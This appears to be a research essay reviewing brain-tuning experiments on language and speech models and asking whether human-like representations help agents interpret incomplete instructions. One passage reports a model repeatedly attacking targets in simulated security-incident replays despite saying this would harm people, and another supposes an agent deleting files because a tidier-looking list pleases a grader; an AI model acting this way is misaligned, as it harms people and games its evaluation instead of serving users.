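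| Model and text | Participants whose brain score fell after removal | Did the control beat the model with removal? | Areas with a significant difference | Did brain-tuning beat the untouched model overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, novel | 7 of 8 | Yes (p < 0.001) | All five | Not significantly |
| BERT, radio stories | 6 of 6 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Syntax, semantics | Yes |
| GPT-2, novel | 7 of 8 | Narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055) | None | Not significantly |
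| GPT-2, radio stories | 3 of 6 | No consistent difference | None | Yes |
| Llama, novel | 7 of 8 | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, semantics | Yes |
| Llama, radio stories | Unclear | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, morphology | Yes |

(The five areas are syntax, semantics, morphology, discourse and reasoning. For the last row, the paper gives a count of eight participants, but the dataset has only six.)

Removal hurt BERT and Llama on both sets of recordings. The exception was GPT-2 with the radio stories, where removal worked for only half of the participants and did no consistent damage. This is what we would expect if losing brain-predictive information caused the damage in the other cases. Averaged over all six pairings of model and recordings, the control did significantly better overall, but not significantly better in any one of the five areas.

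The win rates do not measure how large the damage was. If one version scores 71.2% on a dataset and another 70.9%, and each varies by about 0.1 points between runs, the difference is significant with six runs each. It counts as a full win, just as a 20-point difference would, although a user would notice only the larger one.

Merlin and Toneva also compared linguistic ability only for participants whose recordings had produced a lower brain score without a significant loss in word prediction. With BERT and the novel, six of the eight participants met this condition. The exclusion is reasonable, since the comparison is uninformative if the removal failed. But it also favours models that lost the most information in training, whether or not that information was related to the brain.

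### Whether the control lost as much

The shuffled control almost certainly lost less information than the model trained on real recordings. Real brain activity depends on the text, so the brain head can use many features of the text to predict it, and the flipped corrections then erase those features. Shuffled recordings have no lasting relationship with the text, so the head finds few useful features for the corrections to erase.

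The shuffled-recording control rules out damage from the procedure itself, but not damage from losing a lot of information of any kind. For example, if a model held 100 independent pieces of linguistic information, all equally useful to the probes, training against real recordings might erase 20 of them, while training against shuffled ones might erase two by accident. Training against real recordings would then do ten times as much damage, even if the brain's use of those 20 pieces had no special importance.

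Merlin and Toneva partly answer this by reporting that both versions predicted words about equally well. A model that had lost a lot of general information should have predicted them less well. But they checked only that the difference was not significant, which doesn't show that the two were equal. A model could also lose information that a probe tests for, such as whether a sentence elaborates on the one before, with little effect on its next-word predictions.

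Some of the erased information may also be trivial. Hadidi and colleagues found that sentence position and word rate explain much of GPT2-XL's brain score on several datasets. The Holmes benchmark includes a test of sentence length, so a model that lost this kind of information could score lower without losing any concept it shared with readers.

A stronger control would erase the same amount of information unrelated to the brain. Researchers could build a false "recording" from random mixtures of the model's activations and add noise until the text predicted it as well as the real recording. They could then flip the corrections against this target. If the model's performance fell just as much, the brain recordings would have no special role.

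The result for the brain-tuned version has a similar problem. It beat the shuffled control in all six pairings, each time with p < 0.001, but only the control had been trained with flipped corrections. For GPT-2 and the novel, brain-tuning significantly raised the brain score for only two of the eight participants, yet the tuned version still clearly outperformed the control. Part of its advantage may therefore come from damage to the control. Comparing it with the untouched model avoids this problem, but that model had no further training on the stories, so an advantage over it could come from the extra training. The experiment lacks a control trained on shuffled recordings without flipped corrections.

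### Speech models trained on brain recordings

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, did include that comparison. They worked with speech models, which process sound rather than text. According to earlier research they cite, these models match the brain's language regions mostly because both respond to low-level features such as speech sounds. Brain recordings from people who understood what they heard might give the models more information about meaning.

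The researchers used three models of about 90 million parameters each: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder. The brain recordings came from eight people who each listened to 27 radio stories, 6.4 hours in total. The researchers added a layer that predicts voxel activity from a model's average output over a stretch of audio. They then trained this layer and most of the model to reduce the squared error of the predictions, with a separate version for each listener. They trained on 24 stories, used two to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining one.

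To find out how much a brain score owes to low-level features, they removed whatever a feature could predict from the model's activations and measured the score again:

impact = 100 × (original score − remaining score) ÷ original score.

If removing speech sounds lowers the score for a model's match with the brain from 0.30 to 0.12, their impact is 60%. Brain-tuning raised the match with language regions and lowered this impact, so the match depended less on sound alone. It also improved results on tasks where knowledge of meaning helps.

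Moussa and colleagues found that tuning on brain recordings shuffled in blocks and tuning on the activations of a larger speech model both gave worse results than tuning on the intact recordings. Further training on the audio alone left the models' results about the same. These controls are much stronger evidence than a comparison with the untouched model, because they show that the content of the recordings mattered.

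When the researchers trained the speech models to match the activations of text models (GPT-2 and Llama 2), the speech models got better at recognising speech sounds and classifying types of sentence. Brain-tuning produced its largest gains on the same two tasks. Brain recordings may therefore have helped by supplying information that speech models lack and text models already have. If so, an agent that reads files and is built on a large text model would benefit less from them.

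The tasks also had little to do with interpreting a request, so an agent could excel at them and still delete the wrong files. One task, for example, was to sort sentences from a speech collection into those designed to reveal dialect, those that cover many sounds, and more natural ones.

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, looked at where in the model the changes occur. Before brain-tuning, the upper-middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT matched the brain's language regions best, and the match became worse towards the output. After brain-tuning, the late layers matched best and were also the best at recognising speech sounds and sentence types. Tuning made little difference to identifying single words, perhaps because the models were already good at it. If the same happened in an agent, human-like information would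 sit closer to the layers that produce its actions, but nobody has tested whether this would change those actions.

### From one listener to many

A model tuned on one person's brain might learn that person's peculiarities. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained speech models on brain recordings from three listeners together, about 16 hours each, and kept the other five listeners for testing. Presenting the three listeners' responses to each piece of audio one after another worked better than predicting their average response, possibly because averaging discards useful signals.

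The jointly tuned models improved brain scores by up to 50%. They reached a given score with a new listener using a fifth of the usual recordings, and the improvement carried over to a separate dataset in which 16 people heard a different story. They also did better on tasks involving meaning. *BrainWavLM* (2025), which tuned another speech model, also found that the gains transferred between people, and that the final layers came to represent meaning more and sound less. The transfer between people is good evidence that brain-tuning captures something listeners have in common.

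*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to text models and to people who read stories in both English and Chinese. The tuned models did better than the untuned ones at predicting brain activity and on most language tasks. The tests covered several languages, including some in which the participants were not fluent, so the models had not simply picked up the participants' vocabulary. But like Merlin and Toneva's comparison with untouched models, this comparison does not separate the effect of the brain recordings from that of further training.

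### Steering a model with scans of people reasoning

All of these recordings were made while people read or listened, but following an instruction also requires working out what to do. Xiao and colleagues used recordings of ten adults solving 70 logic problems with invented words, such as "All blons are pink, and Ken is a blon, so Ken is pink". The participants pressed a button to answer true or false and were right 86.4% of the time. Ten language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters scored from 71.4% to 97.1% on the same problems.

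The researchers first fitted weights W that convert a model's activations x into predicted brain activity Wx. When a model got a problem wrong and a participant got it right, they changed the activations so that the prediction moved closer to the participant's recorded activity y. In the version of the method that uses squared error, the direction of the change is

Wᵀ(y − Wx).

Suppose two activations are 2 and 1, and one voxel has weights 0.5 and −1. The predicted activity is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the recorded activity is 1, the direction is (0.5, −1), so the first activation should rise and the second should fall. A step of 0.4 in that direction gives activations of 2.2 and 0.6 and a prediction of 0.5, halfway to the recorded value.

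In six models, this corrected every wrong answer, and random signals did much worse. But the 100% figure overstates what the method could do for a user. The program needed access to the right answer, because it checked every few steps whether the model's answer had become correct and stopped as soon as it had. It also tried the recordings of every participant who had solved the problem and needed only one to work. Each problem had only two possible answers, so any change large enough to reverse a wrong answer made it right. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to answers that were already correct, it made 1.6% of them wrong with the smallest permitted changes and 37.6% with the largest.

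A more useful test applied an average of the successful changes to new problems, for which the program had no answers to check. The average helped four of the six models and had no effect on the other two. Random directions didn't help.

In the strongest experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained all ten models on the correct answers, with and without the brain signal. On new problems with the premises in every possible order, the signal improved scores by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The average gain of 2.2 points was statistically significant. The signal also helped with a kind of logic that was not in the training. On those problems, Mistral-7B's best of five runs with the signal reached 83.7%, compared with 70.5% for its best run without it, though comparing best runs exaggerates typical gains.

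Training with random signals in place of the recordings also worked better than training with answers alone. The real recordings did significantly better than the random signals, so they accounted for part of the gain, but if they had been compared only with answers alone, the whole gain would have seemed to come from them.

The improvement also did not depend on a higher brain score. Training raised the similarity it targeted, but the ordinary brain score, calculated over all the problems, did not consistently rise or fall. Xiao and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, and that their method used brain signals only where the model was wrong and the participant was right. The study therefore supports using selected brain recordings as a training signal, but not choosing the model with the highest brain score.

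Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same after the training, so the method did no harm there, but it helped only with reasoning problems. Training with a second set of recordings, in which people compared the shapes and textures of images, produced similar gains. Both tasks have one correct answer and include all the information needed to find it, whereas the user with the untidy folder has left something out.

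### An attempt with moral judgements

Moral judgement is closer to what advocates of brain data hope for. In the study that Mineault and colleagues' survey cites, researchers used brain scans of people who read about intentional and accidental wrongs and rated how moral the actions were. They trained four BERT-family models on both the scans and written questions about common-sense morality, and compared them with models trained only on the questions.

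Several hundred training runs produced no consistent improvement. The largest gain, 2.5 points for one of the BERT models, was within the margin of error. Brain scores did not rise significantly either, including in regions linked to moral reasoning and understanding other minds.

The null result is hard to interpret because the training did not raise the models' brain scores. If the models never became more brain-like, the experiment could not test whether brain similarity improves moral judgement. It does show that adding brain recordings to the training data is not enough to change a model in the intended way. The scans covered few scenarios, and the researchers summarised each brain image as about a thousand numbers, so the relevant signal may have been too weak to learn from.

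### Neural data and similarity judgements in vision

Dapello and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried a similar intervention on vision models, training them to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. The models came to behave more like people and became harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Xiao and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their own, but it concerns a different sort of reliability. An adversarial image still has a clear correct label, whereas an underspecified instruction may have no single correct reading.

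Brain recordings are expensive, but people's judgements about which things are alike cost far less to collect. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe earlier work in which most unmodified vision models matched human similarity judgements poorly, but a simple linear transformation learned from such judgements could close much of the gap. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) trained one model to imitate people's similarity judgements and then used it to reshape the representations of other vision models. The reshaped models agreed better with people and did better on other tasks, including some with images unlike their training data.

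This is the most encouraging result for shared concepts, because changing how a model groups things improved its performance on tasks other than grouping. It also suggests that brain recordings may not be necessary. A developer who wanted an agent to group contracts and drafts as people do could instead ask people to compare documents.

Wynn and colleagues' experiment with a simulated agent also counts as an intervention, since the experimenters chose which actions the agent treated as similar. But those similarities directly determined how the agent applied what it learned about one action to another. A language model, by contrast, can represent two files as similar and still treat them differently because of a word in the prompt.

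### Where the model starts

Making a model more human-like could also make it worse at learning from people for a while. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory, C, the useful information in a teacher's answer, is lowest when the student and teacher disagree 50% of the time. If training reduces their disagreement from 80% to 60%, C falls from 0.28 to 0.03, and the student needs almost ten times as many answers. A further reduction from 40% to 20% raises C from 0.03 back to 0.28.

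Their evidence for the U-shape comes from comparing existing vision models, so other differences between the models could explain it. A better test would change one model's similarity to people in small steps and measure its learning at each step. This would show whether the dip occurs within a single model.

A current language model probably matches people's judgements on well over half of everyday comparisons, so the theory predicts that more similarity would help it. The left side of the U matters mainly for interpreting experiments that remove brain similarity. Merlin and Toneva's method pushes correlations with brain activity towards zero, which loosely corresponds to the bottom of the U. Their results therefore can't show how well a model would do if it organised language in a consistent but thoroughly unhuman way. Such a model might do well, in which case brain similarity would be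 one of several routes to linguistic ability.

### Testing intent recovery directly

No published intervention seems to have measured intent recovery. Researchers could do so by training separate copies of one open model on real brain recordings, recordings shuffled in blocks, the same stories without recordings, and human similarity judgements. They would run every copy in the same harness on incomplete tasks, such as those in LHAW, and confirm that the brain score of the copy trained on real recordings had risen.

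The experiment would need to be large, because the gains so far are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two success rates near p, each copy needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

independent runs. With p at 50% and d at 2.2 points, the average gain from Xiao and colleagues' brain signals, n is about 8,100. That is 28 runs of each of LHAW's 285 instructions. Comparing the copies on the same instructions would reduce the number somewhat, while repeated runs of one instruction are not fully independent and would increase it.

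| What researchers changed | What happened | Did they test incomplete instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Removed brain-predictive information from text models | Probes of grammar and meaning did significantly worse in four of six pairings | No |
| Trained the same text models to predict brain activity | Probes did better than on the untouched model in four of six pairings | No |
| Trained speech models on one listener's recordings | Better recognition of speech sounds and sentence types | No |
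| Trained speech models on three listeners' recordings | Higher brain scores for new listeners, better results on tasks involving meaning | No |
| Trained text models on bilingual readers' recordings | Better results on most language tasks, in several languages | No |
| Added signals from people solving logic problems | 2.2 points more on new true-or-false problems, no consistent change in the ordinary brain score | No, the problems were complete |
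| Trained text models on scans of moral judgements | No consistent gain in accuracy or brain score | No, the questions were complete |
| Trained vision models on macaque recordings | More resistance to adversarial images | No |
| Trained vision models on human similarity judgements | Closer agreement with people, better results on unfamiliar images | No |
| Gave a simulated agent more human-like similarities | Faster learning of values, fewer harmful actions | No, the agent got feedback after every action |

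## What shared representations can and cannot supply when an instruction is incomplete

Even without an experiment, we can calculate an upper limit on how much brain similarity could help a model work out what a person wants. Interpreting an incomplete instruction means estimating which of several things the person wants, given what they said. An agent with human-like concepts may estimate this as well as anyone could and still often be wrong, because people who use the same words want different things.

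### The folder as a problem of inference

Let g be a goal the user might have and i the instruction. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies programs that give each other instructions, uses Bayes' rule:

P(g | i) ∝ P(i | g) × P(g).

P(g) is how common the goal is, and P(i | g) is how likely someone with that goal is to choose those words. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The program estimates P(i | g) by calculating how likely it would be to give that instruction itself if it had that goal. Shared concepts should help most at this step, because the method works only if the program uses words as the user does.

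Suppose half of users want their old drafts archived and half want them deleted. Of those who want them archived, 30% would say "tidy". Of those who want them deleted, only 20% would, because more of them would say "clear out". The probability that someone who says "tidy" wants the drafts archived is then

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60%.

An agent that shares human concepts perfectly would correctly estimate that 60% of these users want the drafts archived. It would archive them and be wrong for the other 40%. An agent with an odd idea of "tidy" might estimate the two shares at 10% and 40%. It would conclude that only 20% of these users want the drafts archived, delete them and be wrong for 60%.

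More human-like concepts can therefore cut the error from 60% to 40% but no further, because the remaining uncertainty is about what the user wants, not what the word means. To reduce it, the agent needs information about the user. For example, it could check what happened to the drafts from the user's last project. Suppose 90% of the users who want archiving now also archived last time, compared with 30% of those who want deletion. Or the agent could ask the user, and suppose it gets a correct answer 95% of the time.

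| What the agent relies on | Wrong for |
|---|---|
| An odd idea of "tidy" | 60% of users |
| Perfectly human concepts | 40% |
| Human concepts and the user's last project | 18% |
| One question | 5% |

Accurate concepts also help an agent judge whether it needs more information, which the table doesn't show. An agent would know to look further if it knew the odds were 60 to 40, but might not bother if it wrongly believed they were 95 to 5.

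The table also treats both mistakes as equally bad. If an unwanted deletion would take eight hours to repair and an unwanted archive folder two minutes, the agent should archive the drafts even after the user answers "delete". There is still a 7% chance that the answer was a slip, so deleting has an expected loss of 35 minutes, compared with about two for archiving. The agent needs only an accurate idea of which action it can undo to make this choice, not better concepts or a question.

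Similarity can fill default gaps, because nearly everyone wants the same thing and knowing what people want is enough. For a personal gap, it supplies only an initial estimate of what the user wants. In an open gap, the user hasn't decided, so there is no answer to infer, though human-like concepts might help the agent suggest sensible options.

### Evidence from what the person is doing

People often leave an instruction incomplete because the listener can work out the rest from the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The listener can infer from the plates how many to bring.

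Their program, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that the instruction summarises part of it. It combines the words with the person's actions:

P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan).

A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan, and a planning program estimates how well each plan fits the person's actions. CLIPS then takes the step with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. It does not treat its own past actions as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had done nothing so far might conclude that the person was pursuing a goal that needed no help. Likewise, an agent working on a folder shouldn't infer that the user wants to keep the drafts just because it hasn't moved them yet.

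Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on a puzzle with locked doors and on simulated housework. It was more accurate and more helpful than a program that took instructions literally, one that only watched the person's actions, and GPT-4V. Its conclusions closely matched those of human raters. An explicit calculation about the person's plans produced these human-like interpretations, and the language model's role was to score wording.

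But the researchers gave CLIPS a short list of possible goals, such as four coloured gems, and treated them all as equally likely. Nobody could write such a list for the folder. An agent working on the folder has to think of the plausible goals itself, and human-like concepts could well help it do so.

### When a listener's brain follows a speaker's

The best evidence that similar brain activity accompanies understanding comes from pairs of people. In *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010) used fMRI to record a woman's brain activity as she told an unrehearsed 15-minute story about her first year of high school. They then scanned 11 people as they listened to a recording of the story. For each brain location, they predicted the listener's activity from the speaker's activity at the same location, using nine copies of the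 speaker's signal shifted by up to six seconds in either direction.

The speaker's activity predicted the listeners' in many regions, including some associated with meaning and with understanding other people. In most of these regions, the listeners' activity lagged the speaker's by one to three seconds, but in some frontal areas and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, it came first. There was no significant match when people who knew no Russian heard a Russian story, or when the original listeners' activity was compared with the same speaker's activity during a different story.

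After the scan, the listeners wrote down what they remembered, and six raters scored their accounts. Listeners with more extensive coupling tended to understand more (r = 0.55), but this narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation was stronger (r = 0.75) and significant for coupling in areas where the listener's activity came before the speaker's. With 11 listeners, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

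Stephens and colleagues describe the coupling as a mechanism by which brains convey information, and they take the lag as a sign of cause. The lag suggests that the speaker's thoughts shaped the listeners' brain activity, as one would expect if they were hearing her words, but it doesn't show that the coupling made them understand. Understanding could produce the coupling, and a listener whose attention wandered would lose both. The listeners' early activity doesn't settle this either, because someone who follows a story well can better predict what comes next. An experiment would have to change the coupling and test whether comprehension changed as a result.

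Later work supports the correlation. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy*, which used light to track blood oxygen, also found coupling only when communication succeeded. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* found coupling across the brain's language areas in natural conversation. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned both partners during free conversations and found the strongest coupling in areas associated with social cognition. Many brain scores for language models cover only the language regions, so they would miss those areas.

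This is hard to apply to a folder agent for two further reasons. First, the coupling disappeared when speaker and listener had different stories in mind, so it was not a lasting resemblance between their brains. A high brain score may show that a model processes language somewhat as people do, but not that it has the same things in mind as a particular user. Second, the raters scored how much listeners remembered of what the speaker said, whereas an agent with an incomplete instruction needs information the user left out.

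### Concepts as a precondition

Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI must share concepts before they can share values. In one of their examples, a young child sees the same amount of juice go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall one holds more. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

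Even if shared concepts are necessary for following an incomplete instruction, an agent that has them may still fail. For example, two adults who both understand volume can disagree about who deserves more juice. The paper makes this case by argument and example and does not test it in an experiment.

It also gives a reason to doubt that shared words are enough. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. It could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "stage in a rabbit's life", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. Rane and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding depends on a shared conceptual structure. They add that people keep adjusting their concepts to each other as they talk, and they want AI systems to do the same. On that view, similarity fixed during training is a starting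 point, and the agent still has to find out what this user means by "tidy".

In the earlier experiment, Alice didn't know that she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building, and only 70% of participants correctly inferred her preference. When the person knew about the shortcuts, or preferred the place that was reachable without them, 98% or 99% of participants inferred the preference correctly. The participants who misjudged what Alice wanted had human brains and presumably shared most of her concepts. A model is unlikely to be more brain-like than they were, so similarity to human brains alone probably wouldn't prevent such mistakes.

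An observer that believed exactly what Alice believed about the city would not have made that mistake, but it couldn't have told her about the unlocked building. A useful assistant has to know both the actual situation and what the person believes about it.

Rane and colleagues also calculated how much an agent could lose by ignoring the person's view:

loss ≤ γR ÷ (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

R is the largest possible reward for a single step, and the mismatch is the largest difference between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when later consequences matter more. The multiplier γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The formula gives an upper limit rather than a typical loss, but it suggests that misjudging what a user knows could be much more harmful on a long job than on a short one.

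### The same representation, a different action

Even an agent that represents files exactly as the user does might treat them differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in networks simple enough for exact proofs. In a two-layer linear network, one set of weights, W₁, turns the input x into internal activations, and a second set, W₂, turns those into the output:

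output = W₂W₁x.

Suppose three folder agents of this kind judge files by two features. Let d be 1 if a file belongs to the client deal and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if the file is out of date and 0 otherwise. An agent keeps a file if the file's score is above zero and deletes it otherwise.

| Agent | Activations | Score | Signed contract | March draft | Lunch menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d and a | 2d − a | 2 | 1 | −1 |
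| B | d and a | d − 2a | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 0.2d and a | 10 × 0.2d − a | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A and B have identical activations, so they would score the same on every measure of similarity, but only B deletes the March draft. C represents the draft and the lunch menu as almost the same (0.2 apart, compared with 1 for A), yet it makes all the same choices as A.

Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. For many of these solutions, the activations can take almost any form. In one network, they arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting the output. They also used one network's activations to predict another's, as an encoding model does with a brain. How well this worked depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether the networks did the same task. Representational similarity analysis reliably showed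 what a network did only when something else restricted its representations.

They found one such restriction. If random noise disturbs a network's weights, it adds an expected error proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs. For the three files, this is 9 for agent A and about 103 for agent C, whose large output weight magnifies any disturbance. The solutions that minimise this error all have the same pattern of similarities, which the task determines. Neither noise in the input nor the need to perform well on new data has this effect.

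This restriction gives the hopeful reading some support. Brains may favour robust solutions because the strength of their connections fluctuates, and some training methods favour small weights. If brains and models are both pushed towards such solutions, a match between their representations would be better evidence about what they do.

The proofs apply only to two-layer linear networks. The researchers also trained a small nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing how it classified any training image. These results show that a network's representations can change while its behaviour stays the same, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

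### Before and after a model's decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same separation in real language models. They gave 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the activations of every pair of models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They split each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point, which they treat as the decision, and 0.274 after it.

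If the same is true of similarity between models and people, brain scores from a model's middle layers could miss how it chooses an action.

However, a similarity score of 0.875 is poor evidence that the models learned anything in common, because copies with random weights averaged 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Chance could also account for part of the score, since Usama and Chang did not subtract a chance level. By the rough formula given earlier, two unrelated models with 3,000 independent activations each would score about 0.79 on 800 questions.

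The low score after the decision, 0.274, is also uncertain. It is hard to reconcile with another of their analyses, which gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers. They took all the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so "after" refers to later layers, not to the process of answering. Late layers prepare the next piece of text in each model's own vocabulary, so they might differ even when two models are about to give the same answer.

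The researchers also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model to detect correct answers was right 66% of the time on another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity that such probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The researchers conclude that the models encode this information but hardly use it. But the probe was weak, so they may have removed the wrong activity.

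The study found that pairs of models had very similar internal representations even on questions where they gave different answers (a CKA score of 0.951, compared with 0.906 where they agreed). The difference between the scores may mean little, because the two groups of questions varied in size, which can affect CKA. But high similarity clearly did not guarantee the same answer. On science questions and popular misconceptions, models were more alike on the questions most of them got wrong, while in mathematics they were more alike on the ones most got right. The study compared models only with one another, so none of these results measures similarity to people.

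### Understanding and motive

Bayes' rule gives an agent the probability of each goal but doesn't determine how the agent acts on it. CLIPS helps because its designers programmed it to reach the person's goal as efficiently as possible. A language model has no such objective written into its code, and its training may have rewarded something slightly different, such as a folder that looks tidy to a grader. Two agents could both estimate a 60% chance that the user wants the drafts archived, yet one could archive them while the other deletes them because a shorter list of files looks better.

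Asking the agent what the user wants would not distinguish the two, since both would give the same answer. In simulated replays of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*).

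What an agent says and what it does can differ for reasons other than motive. Models can apply a concept when a prompt names it but fail to bring it up on their own, as Chlapanis and colleagues found with abstract nouns. An agent might know that the user would miss the March drafts but still delete them because nothing prompted it to consider that.

A researcher could separate these explanations in three steps. First, they would ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether the user would mind losing the drafts. If it says no, it has misunderstood the user, and better concepts or more information might help. If it says yes, the researcher gives it the folder and sees whether it deletes the drafts anyway. If it does, the researcher repeats the task with a reminder to consider what the user would mind losing. An agent that then keeps the drafts had probably failed to think of them the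 first time. If it still deletes them, making its representations more human-like is unlikely to solve the problem.

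## Whether people assume too much shared context

The user may not think to mention the March drafts, and the agent may not consider them. How much a user spells out depends partly on how well they expect the agent to understand, and people misjudge how well they will be understood even when they talk to each other.

### How clear people think they are

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked 40 speakers to each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener while trying to convey one particular meaning of each sentence. They had warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun.

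Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39% of the time. The speaker thought the listener had understood in 46% of those cases, and made the opposite mistake in only 12% of the others. These figures come from a university news report by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. (The report words the 46% differently, but the numbers are consistent only on this reading.) Speakers therefore believed they had succeeded in about

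0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% = 72%

of cases, when the true figure was 61%. Listeners were no help, because they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Other people who knew the intended meaning but only heard recordings did not systematically overestimate the speakers' success, so knowing what a sentence is supposed to mean doesn't fully explain the mistake. Keysar and Henly think that trying to convey a meaning makes it harder to notice that the sentence is ambiguous.

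Five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* extend the finding to typed messages, which are closer to prompts. People who write a sarcastic line "hear" the sarcasm as they type and forget that the reader can't. Someone who types "tidy the folder" may likewise picture a finished folder that the reader can't see. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "common-ground overestimation" and cites earlier research in which speakers overestimated how visible their thoughts were and so told listeners too little.

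### Friends, spouses and related languages

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested whether people take less care when communicating with someone they know well, in *The closeness-communication bias*. In their first experiment, a "director" told a partner which objects to move around a grid of 16 slots. The partner could see into every slot, but five were hidden from the director. When the director said "the mouse", they meant a computer mouse that both people could see, but the partner could also see a toy mouse in one of the hidden slots.

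Partners knew about the hidden slots but still grabbed the wrong object in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. They glanced at the wrong object about equally often in both cases (63% and 65%). Friendship made them slower to correct the wrong interpretation, but no more likely to think of it.

The other two experiments tested speakers, using 30 pairs of students who knew each other well and 24 couples married for an average of 14 years. The speaker said ten phrases, such as "It's getting hot in here", each with four possible meanings, and guessed how many each listener had understood. Speakers overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. Friends understood slightly more than strangers, but the difference was not significant. Spouses understood no more than strangers, although both speakers and listeners were more confident with their spouses.

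Savitsky and colleagues don't conclude that closeness always harms communication. A chef and a sous-chef may understand each other perfectly in their own kitchen, and friends may feel freer to ask questions. The danger is assuming that a shared view in one area extends to another. If a model's activations match the brain's during stories, a user could make that mistake by expecting it to interpret a folder of contracts as they do.

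Friends differ from strangers in many ways besides similarity. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, isolated similarity better by randomly assigning 116 Italian speakers and 296 Mandarin speakers to hear a language that was either close to their own or distant from it. None of them knew the language they heard. For each of 12 sentences, they read a translation, listened to a recording and chose which of four meanings the speaker had intended, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

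| Listeners | Language they heard | Correct | Thought they were correct | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Spanish (close) | 39.8% | 80.1% | 40.3 |
| Italian speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese (distant) | 26.2% | 54.5% | 28.2 |
| Mandarin speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese (close) | 29.8% | 82.8% | 53.0 |
| Mandarin speakers | Spanish (distant) | 32.2% | 77.2% | 45.0 |

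Similarity helped the Italian speakers, who scored about 14 points higher in Spanish than in Chinese but thought they had scored 26 points higher. Among the Mandarin speakers, it raised confidence without improving accuracy. In both groups, differences in confidence statistically accounted for most or all of the extra overestimation.

The study by Ren and colleagues is the best evidence that similarity itself can make people overconfident, and it shows that this can happen even when the similarity is useful. But the study measured how well listeners thought they understood a speaker, and a user giving an instruction is the speaker. The evidence about speakers comes from the smaller experiments with friends and spouses.

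### What people infer from one good answer

People also have to guess what a model can do from the little they have seen of it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

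Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. A small language model trained on people's judgements could predict which pairs would, much better than chance.

These beliefs matter because they determine which jobs people give a model. If h(x) is the share of a person's requests that are of type x, and t(x) is 1 when the model gets that type right and 0 when it doesn't, its success in use is

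Σ h(x) × t(x).

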